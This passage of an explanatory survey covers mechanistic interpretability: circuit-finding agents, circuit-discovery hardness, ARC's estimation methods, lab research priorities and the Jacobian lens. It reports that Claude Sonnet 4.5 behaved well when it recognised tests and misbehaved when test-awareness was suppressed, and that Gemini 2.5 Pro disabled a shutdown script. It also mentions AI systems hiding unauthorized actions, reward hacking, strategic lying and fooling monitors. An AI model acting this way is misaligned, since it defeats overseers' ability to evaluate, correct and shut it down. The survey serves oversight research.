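Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a test that needs no human labels. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions, so a good grouping should put interchangeable heads together. On the GPT-2 name circuit, the experts' groups scored 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, the agent's averaged 0.03 and random groups averaged −0.28. The test can reveal a bad grouping, but it can't detect when a good group has been given the wrong description.

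### Tests with a known answer

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used 84 small transformers, built from RASP programs, to rule out memorised answers. The networks' builders had compiled the programs with Tracr, then retrained the networks to make their weights more natural while keeping the same circuits. In the network that tracks the proportion of "x" characters, for example, the MLP marks each "x" and an attention head averages the marks.

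The agent received five examples of a network's inputs and outputs, along with a list of the components that matter. It had to give each component one of five role labels, describe it in words and say what the whole network does. Khan and colleagues ran the agent with four language models:

| Model | Correct role labels | Description score (0 to 1) | Correct tasks | Code runs without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
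| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The label scores are less impressive than they look, because 72 of the 163 components have the label "mapper" and an agent that always chose it would be right 44% of the time. An agent might also guess some tasks from the five examples without looking inside the network. The descriptions are a harder test. A correct description scored 1 and a partly correct one 0.5, and two AI judges had to agree before a description got the higher mark. Even the best models averaged less than 0.6.

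The stronger models usually started with a hypothesis that fitted their observations, and most failures came when they tried to test it. They planned tests that covered only part of the hypothesis, wrote code that crashed, or never reached a conclusion. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, but nearly half its code runs failed. Stronger models released since then probably make fewer coding errors, but better code won't help if the planned experiment would give the same result whether the hypothesis is true or false.

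Khan and colleagues also tried the agent on a published circuit that adds three numbers in Llama 3 8B. Claude explained eight of the ten components correctly, while GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right. This shows that the method can work on an ordinary trained model, although Claude and GPT-5.4 may have memorized the published explanation. Another benchmark, *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), tests whether agents can do research with sparse autoencoders on their own.

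In both circuit studies, the agents started with circuits that had already been found. Khan and colleagues' circuits had two components on average. For a new behaviour in a large model, a person or a program would first have to find the circuit.

### How hard is it to find a circuit?

A researcher might want to find the smallest set of neurons that still gives the network's answer on one input when all the others are set to zero. Trying every set worked for the tiny XOR networks. But a network with 60 neurons has about 10¹⁸ sets, and a computer that tested a billion sets per second would need 36 years to test them all.

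Testing one neuron at a time is much faster but can give the wrong result. Suppose the network answers "leap" when the contributions of three neurons add up to at least 3, and the contributions are 3, 2 and −2. Removing the second neuron lowers the total to 1 and changes the answer, so that neuron looks necessary. But removing the third neuron as well brings the total back to 3 and restores the answer.

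Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that deciding whether an MLP has a circuit of a given size for one input is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed circuit by running it, but no known method can do the search in a reasonable time for every MLP, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Finding the smallest set of neurons to ablate or patch is also intractable. Restricting the problem to shallow networks doesn't remove the difficulty, and neither does accepting a circuit that is guaranteed to be only slightly larger than the smallest.

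An algorithm-level description has to cover inputs that nobody has examined. Even checking that a proposed circuit matches the network on every possible input can be intractable, because it requires showing that there is no input on which the two differ. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a dataset often fail elsewhere.

Adolfi and colleagues also found useful problems that computers can solve quickly. One is to find a circuit that works on a given input, along with one neuron that the circuit needs. A simple way is to delete neurons one by one until the answer changes. The neurons that remained just before the last deletion form the circuit, and the last neuron deleted is the essential one. The circuit may still contain many neurons that it doesn't need. They point out that a well-known automatic search method, which removes one component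 at a time, is well suited to this easier problem. That would explain why the method sometimes finds interesting circuits but often includes unnecessary parts.

Checking for backup components is also feasible when there are few candidates. If researchers suspect that some of 20 neurons can replace one another, they can test every combination in about a million runs. The computation required depends mainly on the number of candidate neurons rather than the size of the network.

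The hardness results are about the worst case, so they don't show that any particular trained network is hard to explain. Training might produce networks whose structure makes the search easy. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this, but much of that evidence is the mixed record of current search methods, which may simply be poor. The single-input problems can also be converted into a standard logic problem, and existing solvers for it often do well on practical cases even though the worst case is hard. The theorems also concern circuits that give exactly the network's answer and are as small as possible, and researchers can often learn a lot from a circuit that is neither exact nor minimal.

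The results rule out a fast method guaranteed to find the smallest circuit in any network, assuming that NP-complete problems have no fast solution, as most computer scientists believe. An AI doing the research would face the same limit as a human.

### Explanations that nobody reads

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published *AlgZoo*, no longer requires explanations that people can read. ARC expects neural networks to contain structures too complex for anyone to understand fully. It wants explanations in a formal language that an algorithm can use to estimate how the network behaves. Such an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people.

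In ARC's example, an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10¹⁸, so estimating it with random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, with about 3 million runs in total, and multiply the results.

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any architecture, some mechanistic method can estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling can with the same amount of computing. The conjecture assumes that the method gets suitable advice about the network's structure, and the advice can't be much longer than the network's list of parameters. Sampling averages the output over N random inputs, and the mean squared error of its estimate is the variance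 of the output divided by N. With a variance of 1 and 10,000 inputs, the typical error is 0.01.

There is an obvious way to cheat, which is to write the answer into the advice. ARC prevents this by dividing the input into two parts, c and x, and asking for the average over x at a randomly chosen c. If M(c, x) is the network's output, μ(c) is its true average over x, and G(c) is the estimate, the requirement is

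E_c[(G(c) − μ(c))²] ≤ (1/N) E_c[Var_x M(c, x)]

where E_c means the average over c. In the leap-year network, c could be the last two digits of the year and x the first two. In a large network, c can have far more values than the advice has room to list, so the advice has to describe something that helps with all of them.

The conjecture would be of little use if nobody could find the advice, so ARC also proposes a version in which a second algorithm monitors the network's training and produces the advice along the way, using about as much computation as the training itself. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could learn more from reading its code than from running it. ARC accepts that studying a network's weights after training would be hopeless if they were scrambled in this way. It hopes to avoid this problem by recording each structure as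 it forms during training.

### Following averages through a network

ARC's main method so far is cumulant propagation. It uses statistics of the activations at one layer, called cumulants, to calculate those at the next, without running inputs through the network. The simplest cumulants are means, variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure how far a distribution is from a Gaussian, or bell curve.

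A network with two inputs shows how this works. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the network compute

u = ReLU(x₁)

v = ReLU(0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂)

y = ReLU(v − u)

The goal is to estimate the average of y. Before the first ReLUs, both quantities have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6. After the ReLUs, u and v each have a mean of about 0.40 and a variance of about 0.34. If r is the covariance before the ReLUs, the covariance after them is

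r/4 + r²/(4π) + r⁴/(48π) + ...

which is about 0.18 for r = 0.6. The difference v − u therefore has mean 0 and variance 0.34 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.18 = 0.32, or a standard deviation of 0.57. If it were Gaussian, the average of its positive part would be 0.57 × 0.40, or about 0.23.

The true average is 0.18. Ignoring the covariance would have given 0.33, so tracking it removed most of the error. The remaining error comes from treating v − u as Gaussian, when it is exactly zero for about 35% of inputs because both neurons are off. Tracking higher cumulants would help correct for this.

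Wide networks are easier because each neuron adds up many weakly related numbers, which makes its input closer to Gaussian. The covariance between two different neurons is also typically small, around 1/√n in a layer of n neurons. For 256 neurons that is about 0.06, so the r² term in the formula is tiny. But a neuron's covariance with itself doesn't shrink as the network widens, so ARC has to calculate those terms more carefully. Without this and one other correction, making the network wider did not reduce the error.

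### What the estimates can do

The method works well on networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) compared it with sampling on MLPs with 256 neurons per layer. For the same number of arithmetic operations, the best versions had a mean squared error about 1,000 times smaller with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight, the versions that tracked the highest cumulants began to do worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues also proved that the method beats sampling at any fixed depth once the network is wide enough, but the proof covers only polynomial activation functions, not ReLU.

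The advantage was larger for rare events. In one test, the network's last step produced a 1 if a value was above 3 and a 0 otherwise. The method estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error of less than 30%, using as much computation as 5,695 samples would need. That many samples would usually include no such event.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations. ARC's programs often take longer to run than sampling, because ARC has not seriously tried to make them fast. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes related methods that compete with sampling on other random problems, such as counting the solutions to random logic formulas.

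Trained networks are the main obstacle. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains that training can make particular high-order cumulants important. The current method has no way to identify them, so the advice would have to specify which ones to track. ARC compares its result to the first step of a proof by induction, since every network starts with random weights. ARC expects the remaining step, updating the advice after each small change in training, to be much harder. AIcrowd, ARC's partner in the contest on random networks, notes that even on those networks the published methods break down as depth grows.

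Paul Christiano, who has returned to lead the organisation, describes its plan in *Returning to ARC* as two bets. The first is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour was, which he gives less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He writes that, for now, the only way to find out how often GPT-5.6 solves a given kind of maths problem is to run it.

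### What a person still has to check

Suppose an AI studies a leap-year network that uses the short rule, divisibility by 4, and so wrongly classifies 1900 as a leap year. The AI could report its findings as a short description, a proof or a numerical estimate.

The AI's description might be "The network follows the Gregorian calendar", with 199 correct predictions out of 199. Anyone can read this and test it. But if the AI chose the years from 1901 to 2099, the score is no evidence about century years in general. A person has to choose some of the tests, or at least make sure that the AI didn't see them while writing the description. If a language model makes the predictions, it could get all 199 right from its own knowledge of the calendar, so researchers should also score it with no description or with a false one. They would still need interventions to test the steps inside the network.

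The proof might establish that the network is right for every year from 1901 to 2099. A small program can check each step, so nobody has to read the proof or trust the AI that wrote it. A person still has to read the statement being proved and confirm that it refers to the right network. Here the statement is true, but it leaves out 1900. The proof could also just run the network on all 199 years, so its length matters, as it did for the compact proofs about small transformers. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims for automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees. For a language model, writing the statement may be the hardest part, since nobody has a mathematical definition of a harmful answer.

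The estimate might be that the network is wrong for 0.75% of years, which is correct because the short rule fails on three years in every 400. This reveals a problem that the description and the proof did not, but it doesn't identify the years. A person could then request a separate estimate for each pair of final digits. The estimates would be 75% for "00" and zero for all the others, which is nearly enough to work out the missing rule. So people can learn something about a network's procedure from an explanation they can't read, if they can use it to get enough estimates.

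They would still need a reason to trust the estimates. Wu and colleagues could check theirs by running the networks on about 17 billion random inputs. Nobody can run enough inputs to check an estimate for an event with a probability of 1 in 10¹⁸. Confidence in such an estimate has to come from the method's record on more common events and smaller networks, or from a mathematical argument that the method works.

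ARC argues that the estimator doesn't need to verify the advice it receives if the algorithm that writes the advice is accurate on average across training runs. This is reasonable for a fixed algorithm that people have studied and tested. It is much less reassuring if the advice comes from an AI that might deliberately make its own failures look rare, because good results on other networks wouldn't show that its advice about this one was honest.

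People would also have to decide what to estimate. ARC's plan uses a "catastrophe detector" that labels outputs as catastrophic or not. The detector could itself be a team of language models. Even a perfectly accurate estimate of how often it labels outputs catastrophic could miss real catastrophes that it fails to recognize. ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector could learn to fool it.

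## Is a full algorithmic description needed?

The Alignment Research Center has given up on explanations that people can read, but it still wants to account for everything a network does. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic used to aim for a full account too, but both have moved to problems where a partial understanding of a model is useful.

### Why DeepMind's team changed course

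*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) explains why DeepMind's team stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team mainly wants artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) to go well, and it wants its research to be useful within about ten years. It was disappointed with progress towards full descriptions. Feature dictionaries had significant errors that showed no sign of going away, self-repair made ablations hard to interpret, and models built to be readable looked too expensive for frontier systems.

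Models had also become harder to describe. A model that works as an agent may write thousands of tokens, call tools and react to the results. A complete account of how it predicts one token would cover only one step of that process.

The team now measures its progress on proxy tasks, problems in current models that resemble those it expects in future models. In one, some researchers train a model to have a hidden goal and others try to discover it. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them mainly by how well they reconstructed activations. It now regards this as a mistake, because nobody knew what a slightly lower reconstruction error would let them do.

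Its main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests, and behaved well in them. Researchers then used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations related to being in a test. When they subtracted this direction, the rate rose to about 8%.

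The researchers did this without knowing how the model recognises a test. The experiment gave Anthropic good reason to distrust the 0%, but the 8% doesn't measure how the model would behave in real use. Some other directions also stopped the model from mentioning tests but didn't lead it to blackmail anyone, and changing activations can have side effects.

DeepMind's team investigated another case without looking inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and suspected that conflicting instructions had caused this. When they added an instruction that shutting down took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

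*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* still treats full reverse-engineering as one bet among several, but argues that researchers should judge it by results on practical tasks. A comment under it objects that hardly anyone could have justified the most important breakthroughs this way. Newton and Darwin would have struggled to predict how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had the theories. This is a good reason for some researchers to work without a practical goal, but not a reason to choose reverse-engineering in particular.

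### Why Anthropic's team changed course

A year later, in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team's main aim had been to understand models fully by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, the team had moved towards research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It was also studying what Lindsey calls model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

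One reason is that developers may become less able to catch problems by reading what a model writes. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found that reading the chain of thought is a less reliable way to monitor GPT-6 Astra than GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepMind's team could explain the shutdown case easily because Gemini's confusion was obvious from its chain of thought. The same investigation would be much harder with a model that didn't write its confusion down.

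Another reason is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions. Anthropic's team now helps investigate such incidents, which often means finding out what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in the context led to its decision. Developers also need to anticipate how training will affect a model's behaviour.

According to DeepMind's team, Lindsey's group often starts with an interesting behaviour and explores it freely, using an objective task mainly to check the result at the end. DeepMind's team usually recommends choosing a task earlier, because researchers can easily spend months on something interesting that leads nowhere. But it accepts that free exploration suits Lindsey's group, which is often among the first to examine new frontier models.

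### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao of OpenAI, one of the researchers behind the sparse Python models, defended the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025), published in the same month as DeepMind's announcement. He compares partial methods to adding print statements to a faulty program, and full understanding to using a debugger. Each print statement reveals a little, but the overall picture can be misleading. A debugger shows the program's workings directly and often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. Gao expects full understanding to be most valuable when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour. For example, a model that is secretly working against its developers might behave just like an honest one.

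Gao also wants knowledge that will still apply to future models. If developers don't know why a safety method works, they can't tell when it will stop working. For example, subtracting a direction helped with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but without knowing why, developers can't predict which changes to the model would make the method fail.

DeepMind's team worries that research without practical tasks lacks feedback. Gao replies that researchers can measure progress by how simple a circuit is and how well it performs on strict tests. Every existing method scores zero on the field's strictest tests, so there is plenty of room to improve. Some circuits in sparse models need only about half a dozen attention channels and neurons to explain behaviours roughly as complex as the GPT-2 name task, which took 26 whole attention heads. Gao acknowledges that this comparison is imperfect, because the sparse models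 were designed to be easier to interpret. The next goal could be a readable model as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. Researchers might learn from it how to build a readable GPT-2.

Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible. One reader defended pursuing it anyway, arguing that a research direction is promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of work, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. By that standard, whether the methods keep improving matters more than the small size of today's readable models.

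### Could a person hold the description?

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, reject the aim itself, arguing that the field rests on a flawed assumption and that years of effort have failed to provide insight into AI behaviour. They object that a system as complex as a large model may not have a description short enough for a person to grasp.

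The claim about past results is too strong. Researchers have found that Claude sometimes plans a rhyme before it starts the line, and have used what they learned about how it counts characters to find inputs that mislead it. But the argument about compression is harder to answer. A one-terabyte model contains 8 trillion bits, enough to store 800,000 long novels. Even if 99% of this were redundant, the rest would fill 8,000 novels.

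A person might not need to know the full description at once. Programmers work on software that is too large for anyone to remember, and look up the parts they need. A commenter on Gao's post considers a similar goal for neural networks, where a person could answer any particular question about a model given enough time. The commenter thinks this is unattainable too, because a fully reliable answer requires ruling out hidden structure anywhere else in the model that would change it.

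This is also the main argument for a full description. If researchers have explained only part of a model, they can't rule out that the rest will cause behaviour they have never seen. The commenter accepts this but doubts that people can ever account for the rest. A weaker argument might still make an answer more reliable without proving it. The commenter used to be more optimistic about this, but now thinks self-repair and attention heads that work against the right answer make it difficult in practice. If researchers settle for answers that are only more reliable, the commenter sees little reason to call the work ambitious rather than pragmatic.

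### Reading concepts with the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, for example, gives a coarser description. For any point in the model's computation, it lists words for concepts that the model could express, whether or not it does. Anthropic researchers introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

The method measures how a small change to the residual stream at one layer and position affects the stream at the final layer, at the same position and later ones. A Jacobian is a matrix of these effects. If h_ℓ,t is the stream at layer ℓ and position t, the researchers compute

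J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], where t′ ≥ t

The E means an average over starting positions t, later positions t′ and 1,000 prompts similar to the model's training text. This gives one matrix for each layer. To read an activation h, the researchers multiply it by the matrix and then apply the model's usual final steps:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

Here "norm" rescales the vector and W_U converts it into a score for every token. The tokens with the highest scores are the readout.

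Averaging a direction's effects over many contexts separates its general meaning from its use on one prompt. Suppose adding a direction raises the logit of "Texas" by 1 in each of ten contexts. In only one of them, a question about state capitals, it also raises the logit of "Austin" by 3. On that prompt alone, the direction seems to mean "Austin". Over all ten contexts, the average effect is 1 for "Texas" and 0.3 for "Austin".

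The older logit lens applies the model's final steps without the Jacobian. It agrees closely with the J-lens in the last several layers, but the J-lens gives readable results earlier in the model, though its readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

To test the lens, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer", which the model then wrote. The researchers then swapped the amounts of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions in the activations, so that amounts of 5 and 1, for example, would become 1 and 5. They left everything else unchanged, and the model answered "Rugby". Across many categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's top five answers 88% of the time.

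Since the researchers built the lens from effects on the output, these swaps were likely to have some effect. So they also derived a vector for each concept from the model's activations on requests to talk about that concept. They split each vector into a part made of J-lens directions, which typically held only 6% to 7% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-lens part succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the remainder rescaled to the same size.

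The lens can also reveal steps that the model doesn't write down. The researchers asked Claude to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the sentence, the readout included "nine" and, in later layers, "seven". In another test, they asked Claude to count the characters in each line of a passage without writing the count. After a line of 40 characters, the readout included "forty".

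In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey improved the average by grouping similar activations and computing a separate Jacobian for each group. They combined the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard groups that give poor readouts. They also changed how the method traces effects backwards through the model and filtered out spurious tokens. The new version finds intermediate steps more reliably, but it still uses a single matrix at each layer.

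Neither version describes the procedure that connects the steps. The readout for 3² − 2 doesn't show whether Claude multiplied 3 by 3 or remembered the square, or how it subtracted 2. The averaging removes much of this information because it is designed to discard how the model uses a concept on a particular prompt. The phrase "hypothesis-generation tool", from a comment under *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, suits the lens well, because a researcher who sees "nine" knows which intermediate value to investigate.

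The lens also misses information that affects the output. When the researchers asked Claude for the next word of a passage, it correctly supplied an adjective, but "adjective" didn't appear in the readout. It appeared only when they asked which part of speech would come next. *J-Space*, an independent explanation of the method, describes a similar result with a Spanish text. An intervention disrupted the model's explicit reports and flexible reasoning about the language, but not its automatic processing of the text.

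Combinations of up to about 25 J-lens directions account for no more than 10% of the variance in Claude's activations. Variance is a poor measure of importance, as the swaps showed, but the rest of the activations must still carry much of the information the model uses. The basic lens also has directions only for concepts that fit in a single token.

### Which uses need the algorithm?

Detecting a known concept doesn't require an algorithm-level description. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (getting the reward for a task without doing what the developers intended) and probes trained to detect that signal while a model is working. To trust such a probe, developers need to test it on examples of cheating and honest work, including kinds that were absent from the probe's training data. DeepMind's team warns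 that a lie detector could do well in tests by recognising thoughts like "I should lie now" and still miss a strategic lie. Better test cases can expose this problem even if nobody knows how the model decides to lie.

Explaining one incident requires finding its causes and checking that changing them would have changed the outcome, but it doesn't require a procedure that also covers other prompts. In the shutdown case, a clearer prompt was enough. Other incidents may require looking at activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions helped reveal cases where the model seemed to recognise a test without mentioning it. The training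 rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly require true descriptions, so the researchers checked these findings with other methods. An attribution graph can also help explain an incident if someone tests its main links.

Coarse descriptions can sometimes predict behaviour in new situations, although this is harder. The J-lens researchers reasoned that if a model uses the same representations for reasoning as for things it might say, changing what it would say should also change how it acts. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when it wasn't interrupted, and removing the related concepts from its activations largely reversed the improvement. The researchers had predicted the direction of the change, but they couldn't have used this account to predict exactly which decisions would improve.

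Another approach is to train an AI to make the predictions. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes training a model on a large collection of experiments on another model, so that it can answer questions such as when the other model deliberately underperforms. The trained model would make each question testable and produce data to support its answer. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a reply to both Gao and DeepMind's team, also argues that progress depends on working with actual behaviour and data.

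A system like this could predict well in situations similar to those in its experiments. Its past accuracy would be a weaker reason to trust it in very different situations, especially if the studied model behaves differently whenever it recognises a test. In those situations, researchers need to know something about the mechanism behind the behaviour. They may need an algorithm-level description of that mechanism, though not of the whole model. Gao and colleagues had such a description of how their model closes brackets, and used it to predict that the model would fail on long nested lists.

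Guaranteeing that a model will never do something is the most demanding use. Developers can sometimes do this from outside, since a model with no access to a payment system can't make payments. If the guarantee depends on what the model itself computes, it has to cover every part that could affect the result. Suppose the leap-year network's score for "leap" has a further term, r, besides the features D (divisible by 4) and E (a century year that isn't a leap year):

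score = D − E − 0.5 + r

Here r is the combined effect of everything the researchers haven't explained. Without r, the score is 0.5 for every leap year and −0.5 for every other year. If the researchers can prove that r always stays between −0.4 and 0.4, they can guarantee the network never makes a mistake, even if they don't know what r represents.

So a guarantee doesn't require a full, readable description, but it does require a limit on the effect of everything the description leaves out. Researchers have proved such limits for very small transformers, and the Alignment Research Center hopes to replace proofs with estimates for larger networks. Without such a limit, a readable description isn't enough, even if every statement in it is true. For example, if r falls to −0.6 for just one leap year, the score for that year is −0.1 and the network outputs "common".
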